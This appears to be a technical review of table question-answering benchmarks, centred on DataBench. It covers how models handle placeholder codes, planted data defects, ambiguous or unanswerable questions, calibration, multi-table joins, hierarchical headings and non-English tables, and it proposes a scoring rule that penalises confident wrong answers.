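| What is the average weight? | Eight weights are 999, the clinic's code for "not recorded" | Leave out the eight rows and say so |
| What is the average weight of the adults? | "Adult" could refer to age now or age at the last visit | Choose one and state the assumption |
| How many patients came in recently? | "Recently" could mean a week or a year | Ask what the person meant |
| How many patients smoke? | No column records smoking | Say that the table can't answer |

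*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two of these problems, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Given a database and any background knowledge, a question is ambiguous if two or more different queries answer it correctly, and unanswerable if no query does. Two queries count as different if they would return different results on some possible version of the data.

By this definition, the questions about adults and recent visits are both ambiguous. The analyst asks only about recent visits because the two meanings of "adult" will give nearly the same average, while a week and a year will give very different counts. The 999s are a separate problem, since even a question with exactly one correct query can get a wrong answer if the data is wrong.

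### A plausible wrong number

Suppose the 992 recorded weights average 72.0 kg. The obvious program, `df["weight"].mean()`, treats the eight 999 codes as weights and returns (992 × 72 + 8 × 999) / 1,000, or 79.4 kg. It runs without an error, and 79.4 kg is a believable average. If the clinic had left the eight cells empty, pandas would have skipped them and returned 72.0.

If a share *p* of the cells contains a code *c* and the true average is *μ*, the program returns an average of (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pc*. Here, fewer than 1% of the cells raise the average by 7.4 kg. The same codes would also make the program report a maximum weight of 999 kg, which is an obvious error, and overcount the patients above 100 kg by eight, which hardly anyone would notice.

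A wrong unit is harder to detect. Suppose a table lists the weights of 20 patients in kilograms, but someone entered one of them in pounds, as 154. If the other 19 average 70 kg, the error raises the overall average from 70.0 to 74.2 kg. A person can weigh 154 kg, so the analyst would need the patient's height or an earlier weight to be sure the entry is a mistake.

If the person who wrote the gold answer ran the obvious program on the clinic's table, the answer key would contain 79.42. A system that made the same mistake would then score higher on this question than one that left out the codes. DataBench's creators deliberately kept some noise in their tables, so its key could contain answers like this.

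*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, describes the opposite fault in a question about the correlation between gene length and average gene expression. The gold program first removes some genes with a filter that isn't in the question, so a system that follows the question exactly may be marked wrong.

### Tables with planted defects

To test how models handle faulty data, researchers can start with a clean table and damage it themselves, so that they know the right answer. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, did this with 53 questions about 27 public tables. Data scientists cleaned each table, then wrote 260 short programs that plant one of five kinds of defect:

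- missing values
- placeholders and other bad values, such as −1 or 9999
- outliers, such as a taxi fare of $10,000 for a short ride
- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" in one column
- contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts

Each program changes at most 10% of the rows, and the researchers designed it so that the naive calculation would fail or give a wrong answer. The gold answer comes from the repaired table. These are the results for four models that could run Python:

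| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 35.8% | 41.5% | 31.2% | 54.7% | 25.0% |

Each figure is based on about fifty questions, so small differences mean little, but the drops from the clean tables are far too large to be due to chance. They occurred even though the prompt included warnings about all five kinds of defect. GPT-4.1 scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on clean tables but 36 points lower on tables with missing values.

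Some of the failures may be differences of convention. If a body-mass index is missing but the table gives height and weight, RADAR requires the system to calculate it. A system that drops the row gets no point, although many analysts would accept the resulting average. o4-mini scored 67.6% when dropping the row was the right repair and 44.8% when it had to work out or replace a value. Gu and colleagues also saw models apply standard routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without identifying the problem.

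The models in that table are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a 313-item version of RADAR that includes some clean tables. With code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest at 59.7%, followed by GPT-5 Mini at 56.9%.

The team then investigated whether models fail to find the defects or fail to deal with them. Human reviewers checked 154 of the damaged tables and recorded every error that mattered to the question. Three models answered each question from the damaged table, from a copy with the errors marked, and from a copy with the errors already repaired:

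| Model, with code | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

The models could do the calculations almost perfectly. Marking the errors helped much less than repairing them, and the gain from marking was small enough to be due to chance. The markers themselves may have lowered some scores, since a program has to remove them before it can treat a cell as a number.

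Some of RADAR's planted defects apparently didn't change the answer as intended. In 13 of the 154 damaged tables, the study's reviewers found no error that mattered to the question, so these tables needed no repairs. Qwen Plus got only three questions wrong in the repaired condition, so it must have matched the gold answer on at least ten of the 13.

Models also have trouble finding the errors, especially when they read the table directly. Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows in 60 tables without changing the right answer. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows 43.9% of the time when they were near the top and 60.6% of the time when they were near the bottom. When it could use code, the difference was only about three percentage points.

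The team's remedy is to have a model inspect five shuffled copies of the table, combine the suspected errors, and check each one before answering. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points, depending on the model, although the smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, could be due to chance. It also produced false alarms, with Qwen Plus flagging one or more rows in 10 of the 13 tables where the reviewers had found nothing relevant. Most of its false alarms must have been harmless, though, since it still answered 49 of 53 questions about clean tables correctly.

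Models do better when asked about the defect itself. Some questions in *SleuthBench* are directly about a planted problem, such as which label in a column really means "missing". Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got 83.8% of these questions right. The models and tables differ from RADAR's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a buyer who tests a product by asking it to find errors in a spreadsheet may overestimate how well it handles an ordinary question about the same file.

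Data can also be wrong because it is old. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five AI agents by putting controlled faults in the data they received. When asked for India's current population, three reported a figure from the 2011 census as current, although the data included the year. All five did worst when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty and no error message appeared.

### Questions without one answer

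Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested whether models notice that something is wrong with a question. They took 1,800 questions from two text-to-SQL benchmarks and introduced a flaw into each, usually by rewording it. The flaws include ambiguous terms, contradictory conditions and requests for data that the database lacks. Sixteen models received both the flawed and the original versions, with three different prompts:

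| Prompt | Flaws detected | Valid questions for which the model wrote a query |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question contains errors | 93.1% | 52.3% |

Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49.2% of the flaws. The strongest warning made models reject many valid questions, but the warning was false for all of those questions, so the rejections partly measure whether models accept a false warning. The milder warning is a fairer test. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote a query for 99.5% of the valid questions, so a system can be cautious without becoming much less useful.

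With the mild warning, models detected 97.2% of contradictions within a question but only 24.2% of ambiguities. They usually chose one meaning without saying that the question was ambiguous. In the paper's example, a question refers to the "person with id 5" and a model assumes that the person is an actor. Some of these guesses would probably match what a real user meant, so not every missed ambiguity would lead to a wrong answer.

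Sullutrone and colleagues went further by letting models ask questions. In their test, a simulated user knows the intended meaning and answers in the style of the original question. Each ambiguous question appears twice, with a different intended meaning each time, so a system that never asks can normally get at most half of them right. These are the average results for ten models on one of the two datasets:

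| Condition | Accuracy on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|
| Told the kind of ambiguity, but not allowed to ask | 20.3% |
| Relying on its own judgement of the question, allowed to ask | 53.7% |
| Told the kind of ambiguity, allowed to ask | 64.6% |
| Told the intended meaning in advance | 72.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from one good clarifying question, but models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. Claude Haiku 5.5 asked for clarification only 3.0% of the time when it made this mistake, but 59.6% of the time when it was told that the same questions were ambiguous.

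Models that don't ask for clarification also tend to choose the same meaning. On questions where at least five models each favoured a particular meaning, an average of 94% of those models favoured the same one. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that a question is clear, which matters for the contest systems that take a majority vote.

Models can also wrongly label questions as ambiguous. In *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark about hospital records, a two-stage system with GPT-5 mini caught 88.4% of the unanswerable questions and 73.7% of the ambiguous ones, but almost a third of the questions it labelled ambiguous were not.

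### Does the system know when it may be wrong?

A system that isn't sure could give its answer with a confidence, such as 90%, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Stated confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates

Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total, *a*ᵢ is the group's accuracy and *c*ᵢ is its average stated confidence. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

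Even well-calibrated confidence can be useless for deciding which answers to check. The same system would have no calibration error if it stated 69% confidence for all 100 answers and 69 were right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using general multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and stated clearly higher confidence when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, or 80% to 100%.

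DataBench appears to have no published calibration results. Calibration results on general questions may not carry over, because when a system writes code to answer a question, high confidence in the code doesn't justify confidence in the data.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, many of which had no definite answer. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at abstaining. Newer models seem to do better, at least on database questions. In Lin and colleagues' tests without a warning, flaw detection rose from 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.2% for Opus 5.5, and from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

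### Should a general benchmark include such questions?

Benchmark creators often deliberately exclude questions that have no definite answer. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) had annotators remove questions too ambiguous to have one. Even *ARCS* (2026), which describes a benchmark of ambiguous questions, told its annotators to avoid unanswerable ones.

One good reason for this is that many cases need judgement. Two competent analysts could disagree about whether a weight of 154 kg is a mistake, and a benchmark with one gold answer would have to mark one of them wrong. Gu and colleagues kept only defects with an objectively correct repair, which makes marking fair but leaves out many of the decisions that analysts find hard.

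These questions also take a lot of work to write. Lin and colleagues generated 15,192 candidates for eight of their nine kinds of flaw, and human reviewers approved 2,248. Sullutrone and colleagues' automatic checks removed more than 60% of their candidates, but when two experts reviewed a sample of the remaining gold queries, they judged only 83.1% correct. Saxer et al. (2025), in *Query Carefully*, reviewed computer-generated questions by hand and ended up with 80.

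Templates reduce the work of writing questions. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) used them to produce 25,105 questions about tables, about 80% of which deliberately omit information needed to answer them. But its reviewers checked only two examples from each template.

Marking is difficult too. It is hard to prove that no query could answer a question, so Sullutrone and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if a panel of models fails to find a valid query. They also use models to judge whether a system has explained the problem properly, but these models accept some explanations that people reject.

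The main argument for including such questions is that they produce errors users can't notice. If a program crashes, the user knows something went wrong, but a clinic manager who reads that the average weight is 79.4 kg has no reason to doubt it. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero and found that 405 of them, or 70%, had returned a normal-looking wrong result. Checks during the analysis lowered that number to 289, so developers can reduce such errors if they measure them.

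An explanation doesn't always help the user either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an answer that claims to exclude trial accounts when the query includes them. A benchmark that gives credit for stating an assumption should therefore also check that the program followed it.

Vague questions are not unusual either. In *CITBench*, Nan, Gu and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with data-science backgrounds work on tables with AI assistants. The participants tended to start with a broad request and add the details later, and they sometimes corrected themselves. The study is small, but if people with this training ask vague questions, other office workers probably do too.

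The objections are convincing reasons not to mix these questions into DataBench's existing score, because a mixed score would not show whether a system had calculated badly or judged badly. They are much weaker reasons to reject a separate score that is published alongside the existing one and covers only cases on which several experts agree.

### A sixth answer type

DataBench could add "unanswerable" to its five answer types. The easiest way to write such questions would be to delete a column and ask about it, such as removing the ages from the Titanic table and asking for the passengers' average age. A model that gave the real average would show that it had memorized the figure. The writers would have to choose a column whose values can't be estimated from the rest of the table. If they removed gender from the Forbes list and asked for the number of women, a system could still estimate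 it well from the first names and biographies.

The benchmark should also include the same question with the column in place, as Lin and colleagues do with their original questions. Otherwise, a system could score well by rejecting anything that looks suspicious.

For ambiguous questions, the answer key could store a value for each reasonable meaning, and the system would have to return both a value and the meaning it used. Gomm and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks check whether an interpretation is valid and that systems report the interpretation they used. For dirty tables, the gold answer could come from a repaired copy of the table, as in RADAR.

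A simple scoring rule could then penalise wrong answers:

| Response | The table can answer | The table can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong value | −1 | −1 |
| "Unanswerable" | 0 | +1 |

Suppose a test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. System A always gives a value and gets 72 of the 80 right. System B gets 64 of the answerable questions right and two wrong, and labels the other 14 unanswerable. It labels 15 of the 20 unanswerable questions correctly and gives a value for the other five.

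| System | Accuracy on the 80 answerable questions | Points on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72 − 28 = 44 |
| B | 80% | 64 + 15 − 7 = 72 |
| One that always says "unanswerable" | 0% | 20 |

DataBench's current scoring would put A ten points ahead, although A gives 28 wrong values and B gives seven.

More generally, if a wrong value loses *c* points and the system has a probability *p* of being right, giving a value scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. If the question is certainly answerable, "unanswerable" scores 0, so the system should give a value only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If there is a probability *u* that the table can't answer the question, "unanswerable" scores *u* on average, so the system should give a value only if *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *u*.

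The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answers will be used. Using code, GPT-4o got 446 of the contest questions right and 76 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would have scored 370, but with any penalty above about 5.9, it would have scored less than a system that answered no questions. For figures that go straight into a patient's record, even a penalty of 9 may be too low.

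## Several tables, complex layouts and open-ended analysis

Osés Grijalba and colleagues concede that DataBench's questions are short and factual and need no complex reasoning. They say this is largely because there is no standard way to grade longer, more complex questions in a contest. But an office worker's question may need two files, a table with stacked headings, a definition from another document or a chart. It may make sense only as a follow-up to an earlier question, and it may not be in English.

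Other benchmarks test these demands, mostly with models from 2024 to early 2026. The leading models of late 2026 don't appear to have published results on these benchmarks, so the low scores below show what was hard for earlier models and may be out of date.

### Joining tables

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in one table, with a customer number for each, and its customers' addresses in another. To find out how much customers in Lyon spent, a program has to match the customer numbers in the two tables, which is called a join. If the address table lists a customer twice, the join counts that customer's orders twice, without an error message. DataBench can't include questions that need a join because each item names a single table, a limit that Site and colleagues pointed out in their contest paper.

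*ReasonTabQA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,523 questions about 1,932 tables from 30 areas of industry. About 28% of the tables belong to sets of several files or spreadsheet sheets, with an average of five per set. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 67.58%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.20%. The programs that models wrote often failed at the start because they opened the wrong file or used a path that didn't exist.

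*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 28,136 questions adapted from 52 existing datasets. About 29% of the questions involve two or more tables. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 57.9% and GPT-4o 50.7%. But only some of MMTU's 25 tasks are question answering; others involve work such as writing a spreadsheet formula or finding the columns on which two tables can be joined. The overall score therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5 answers questions about several tables.

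The drop in scores from one table to several is clearer when the same team tests the same model. In *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model tables as Markdown text. It scored 71.2% on WikiTableQuestions, 58.4% on MMQA's multi-table questions and 36.4% on MMTU.

### Stacked headings and merged cells

DataBench's tables are flat, with one row of headings and one record in each row below it. Official statistics often look more like this invented table of workers:

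| Region | 2024 | | 2025 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Men | Women | Men | Women |
| North | 310 | 295 | 320 | 301 |
| of which rural | 80 | 75 | 82 | 78 |
| South | 240 | 244 | 246 | 250 |

In a spreadsheet, "2025" would sit in one merged cell above two columns, one for men and one for women. Exporting the sheet as plain text usually leaves the year above the first column only, so a program that looks up "2025" retrieves only the men's figures. The number of women who worked in 2025 is 301 + 250, or 551, but adding up the whole women's column gives 629 because the northern total already includes the rural workers.

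*RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,752 questions about 708 tables with complications like these. One table shows how much time parents spend on childcare, with separate sections for different age groups. To find the total for all children, a model should use only the section for children under 18, because adding the other sections would count some children twice.

GPT-4o matched the gold answer on 60.3% of the fact-checking questions and 38.7% of the numerical ones. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 70.9% and 70.3%. In the same study, GPT-4o's numerical score rose to 53.3% with a method whose first step was to have the model list every heading, with its level and the range of rows or columns it covers, and then arrange the headings as a tree.

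Newer models handle stacked headings better. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.35% on HiTab, an older benchmark of such tables, so stacked headings are not hard in themselves. But on ReasonTabQA, its score fell from 70.15% on simple tables to 62.17% on the most complex ones. GPT-5.2 fell further, from 66.29% to 47.23%.

A table's layout can also carry information that a data file doesn't keep, such as cell colour. *WildTableBench* (2026) tests models on pictures of tables. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9% overall and 55.8% on questions about colour, while GPT-5.2 scored 46.6% and 29.2%.

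### Definitions kept outside the table

A table of school inspections might grade each school from 1 to 4. Counting the schools that failed requires the document that explains the grades, often called a data dictionary. DataBench has no such documents, and the contest rules forbid external data. Its questions can test what a model already knows, such as the meaning of OREB in basketball, but not whether the model can look up a definition it has never seen.

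Hasegawa and colleagues built a benchmark, DataGovBench, from 178 government datasets, 57% of which come with external documents. More than a third of the datasets have several tables, and the tables average about 210,000 rows. The 211 question sets include 95 single questions and 116 that have several parts. The team first had each model write Python after seeing only ten rows. They then tested it inside an agent that supplied a summary of every column, repaired crashed programs and checked the results:

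| Model | All parts right, model alone | All parts right, with agent | Individual parts right, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.0% | 39.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.7% | 38.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.9% | 34.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.2% | 27.0% | 39.1% |

Gemini leads the middle column by a single question set, and Claude got more of the individual parts right. The scores are low partly because one wrong part fails the whole set.

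Most of the wrong answers that Hasegawa and colleagues examined, from Gemini with the agent, had little to do with outside documents or several tables. Missing filters, such as adding "male", "female" and "total" together, caused 32.4% of them, and mishandled formats, such as dates or numbers stored as text, caused another 23.2%. A system could make both kinds of mistake on a DataBench table too. Choosing the wrong table accounted for only 4.3% and misunderstanding a document for 3.9%.

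The team also tried two specialised table agents, InfiAgent-DABench and tablegpt-agent, but left them out of the main comparison because they scored near zero in preliminary runs. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's complexity but gives no exact scores or breakdown of the failures. A weak model may be part of the reason, since TableGPT2-7B, a small model from the same project as tablegpt-agent, got only 6.6% of the question sets right even with the team's own agent. The result is a reason to be cautious about products sold as table specialists, but it doesn't show that specialisation itself is harmful.

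### Analysis, charts and written findings

*TableBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024; a different Wu and Yang) was an earlier attempt to go beyond short facts. Its 886 questions cover fact checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and charts. The tables are small and flat, but the questions can take several steps. One table gives an airline's fuel expense as $9,307 in 2018 and $6,913 in 2017, and puts fuel at 24% and 20% of operating expenses. A question asks how much operating expenses rose. The model has to calculate 9,307 / 0.24 and 6,913 / 0.20, then subtract, which gives about 4,214.

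The percentages used for this answer are presumably rounded, so 24% could be anything from 23.5% to 24.5%. Allowing for rounding in both years, the rise could be between about 2,500 and about 5,900. Another question, which is to estimate expenses in 2019, has no single right answer. DataBench excludes such questions because its scorer needs one stored value.

In 2026, *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* reported higher TableBench scores on two of the four categories:

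| Category | People, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | Best result in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 94.3% | 75.92% | 85.42% |
| Numerical reasoning | 87.1% | 53.01% | 64.48% |
| Data analysis | 82.1% | 41.03% | 26.63% |
| Charts | 86.3% | 62.00% | not given |

The 2024 scores for written answers measure word overlap, while the later paper uses stricter rules for several tasks, so the results don't show that models have become worse at data analysis. The change in rules also makes the gains in the first two rows uncertain. *Beyond Linearization* (2026) still describes TableBench as challenging.

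Some models that did well on other tasks did poorly on charts. On RealHiTBench, DeepSeek-R1 led on most tasks, but only 7.1% of its charts had the right values, compared with 20.1% for GPT-4o. TableGPT2, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for tables, scored higher than both, at 32.5%.

Newer models had mixed results on *SleuthBench*'s questions about how much each column contributes to a result. With Python alone, Claude Fable 5 answered 45.3% of these questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 71.9%. With an added analysis tool, their scores rose to 75.0% and 78.1%, so much of Fable 5's difficulty disappeared once it had a suitable method.

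In the most open-ended task, the model is given data and has to find what is interesting about it. Hasegawa and colleagues took six datasets that came with official reports, extracted 56 findings from the reports, and had GPT-4o compare each one with the closest finding the system produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average score, 0.338 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample of 280 pairs, the systems often found the right topic, but none scored as high as 3 out of 5 for matching the report's figures.

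The low average may understate how well systems analyse data, because the test measures how closely they reproduce one official report. Two analysts can write different but equally sound reports on the same data, and a system gets no credit for a true finding that the official report left out.

### Conversations

People often ask a follow-up question that makes sense only after the first, such as "How many novels do we have in stock?" and then "And in paperback?" *TableEval* includes a task for references of this kind, whereas every DataBench question has to make sense on its own.

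Nan and colleagues tested longer exchanges in CITBench, which has 1,296 tasks. The tasks involve cleaning, matching or changing tables, so they give only indirect evidence about question answering. A simulated user gives instructions over five to eight turns. Some instructions are vague, wrong, unnecessary or out of order, and the user corrects them in the next turn. The researchers based these mistakes on real ones from their user study, in which, for example, one person asked for three age groups and then changed the number to four.

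When models received complete instructions at once, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with an average of 70.33%, and GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 62.14%. In the conversations, GLM-4.7 came first with 71.45%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also overtook Claude, after scoring well below it on complete instructions. Claude may have had an advantage in the first test because the researchers had used it to write the tasks and their reference programs.

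A conversation divides the work into smaller pieces, which may explain why GLM-4.7 scored higher in conversation despite the confusing instructions. In a separate test, spreading a twelve-step task over two turns nearly tripled its score. A benchmark has to separate this benefit from a model's ability to follow a user who changes their mind.

### Languages other than English

A question in Spanish can be difficult for reasons besides vocabulary. In Spain, "1.234" usually means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four, but a program with English settings will read it as a little over one. DataBench's tables and questions are mainly in English, so its score is almost no evidence of how well a model handles such cases. The organisers' Spanish version has had its own shared task, but the overview of the English contest gives no scores from it. Osés Grijalba and colleagues note that most languages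 still have no suitable benchmark.

ReasonTabQA has 1,101 Chinese tables and 831 English ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.44% | 66.96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.84% | 65.74% |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 59.50% | 68.06% |
| Kimi-K2 | 54.19% | 63.43% |

The English and Chinese tables differ, so a model's two scores don't isolate the effect of language. Comparing models within each language is fairer. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was nine points behind Gemini in English and one point ahead in Chinese. A buyer in China who relied on an English benchmark could have rejected the model that scored higher in Chinese.

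*HakushoBench* (2026) tests models on charts and tables from Japanese government white papers. Gemini 3 Pro handled these well, scoring 93.9%, while the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 85.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 67.9%.

### Does a high DataBench score carry over?

The ideal evidence would be many current models that one team had tested on DataBench and on the harder benchmarks in the same way. What exists is a handful of older models in separate papers. The DataBench columns below come from the full-table tests by Xiong and colleagues:

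| Model | DataBench, code | DataBench, reading | ReasonTabQA | MMTU | RealHiTBench, fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 85.63% | 34.48% | 47.17% | 44.6%* | – |
| GPT-4o | 85.44% | 41.57% | 56.90% | 50.7% | 60.31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.03% | 41.95% | 51.92% | – | 51.93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 81.03% | 32.37% | 45.28% | – | – |
| Llama3.3-70B | 74.14% | 35.82% | 37.74% | 45.4% | 53.08% |
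| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.15% | 17.24% | – | 31.0% | 18.65% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.15% | 29.31% | 33.24% | 26.8% | 30.32% |

*The November 2024 version, which may differ from the one tested on DataBench.

Six of these models have scores on both ReasonTabQA and DataBench with code, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.78. Most of the agreement comes from the two Llama models, which are last on both. Among the other four the correlation is only 0.21, and Mistral-Large, which is first on DataBench, is almost ten points behind GPT-4o on ReasonTabQA. With so few models, neither correlation is precise. DataBench can probably identify a weak model, but there is little evidence that it can pick the best of several strong ones.

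Whether a model reads the table or writes code to query it may matter as much as which model it is. On RealHiTBench, where the models had the table in their prompts, Llama3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-7B by about 12 points. On DataBench, it also won by 12 points when both models read the tables directly, but lost by 18 when they wrote code. One pair of small models is weak evidence, but it would be sensible to compare reading scores only with other reading scores.

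A high score on DataBench also doesn't guarantee a similar score on other benchmarks. According to the organisers, the winning contest system used Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. These models scored 38 and 29 points lower on ReasonTabQA than they did on DataBench with plain code. This comparison is fairer than one with the winning system's 95.02%, because the models were tested on ReasonTabQA without the rest of the system. TeleAI produced both the winning system and ReasonTabQA, but the benchmark's comparison of 29 models doesn't include the system.

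There is better evidence that other table benchmarks agree with one another. Pan and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models on ReasonTabQA and on WikiTableQuestions, which uses small Wikipedia tables. The rank correlation between the two is 0.98, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.25% on WikiTableQuestions and only 67.58% on ReasonTabQA. The rank correlation between ReasonTabQA and MiMoTable, a spreadsheet benchmark, is 0.85. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes high correlations more likely. Still, a simple benchmark can rank models in much the same order as a difficult one when the same team tests them all.

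Gains from training carry over less well to other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ReasonTabQA examples, which raised its score on that benchmark by 9.0 points but its scores on four others by only 0.7 to 2.9. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for opening the right tables and answering correctly, led to larger gains on the other benchmarks. The DataBench winners also fine-tuned on that benchmark's questions, so some of their gain may not carry over to other tables.

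Scores from different papers are a poor basis for these comparisons, even when the benchmark has the same name. Pan and colleagues report 89.91% on WikiTableQuestions for Claude Opus 4.5, while *Beyond Linearization* reports 78.6% for the newer Opus 4.7. The newer model is unlikely to be 11 points worse at reading Wikipedia tables. Differences in prompts or marking are a more likely cause of the gap, and they could also have distorted the comparison with DataBench.

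### What richer tasks cost

Tasks closer to real work are harder to mark consistently. On RealHiTBench's analysis questions, GPT-4o scored 73.4 when a model judge marked its answers and 36.4 when a program measured word overlap. The judge was also GPT-4o, which may have favoured its own style. Llama3.1-8B beat the much larger Llama3.3-70B by both measures despite being far behind it on questions about facts and numbers, so the marks may have depended on how the answers were written.

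The marking scheme matters just as much outside table tests. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on 615 questions under standard marking and 50.9% under a stricter "complete answer" scheme. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 under standard marking but slightly lower under the stricter scheme.

Richer questions also take longer to write. RealHiTBench's six student annotators each spent 150 hours collecting tables and 480 hours on questions and answers, or about an hour per question. Hasegawa and colleagues started with 1,840 candidate questions and kept 211. A benchmark that small can't distinguish systems whose scores differ by only a few points. DataBench's plain format, by contrast, allowed more than a hundred teams to enter and a free program to mark all their answers by the same rules.

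MMTU compromises by using varied tasks that all have one checkable answer. To keep marking objective, Xing and colleagues left out tasks such as summarising a table. They also left out multi-turn tasks, because little good labelled data exists for them. They acknowledge that both kinds matter to users. Running GPT-5 on all 28,136 questions would have cost about $490 at August 2025 prices.
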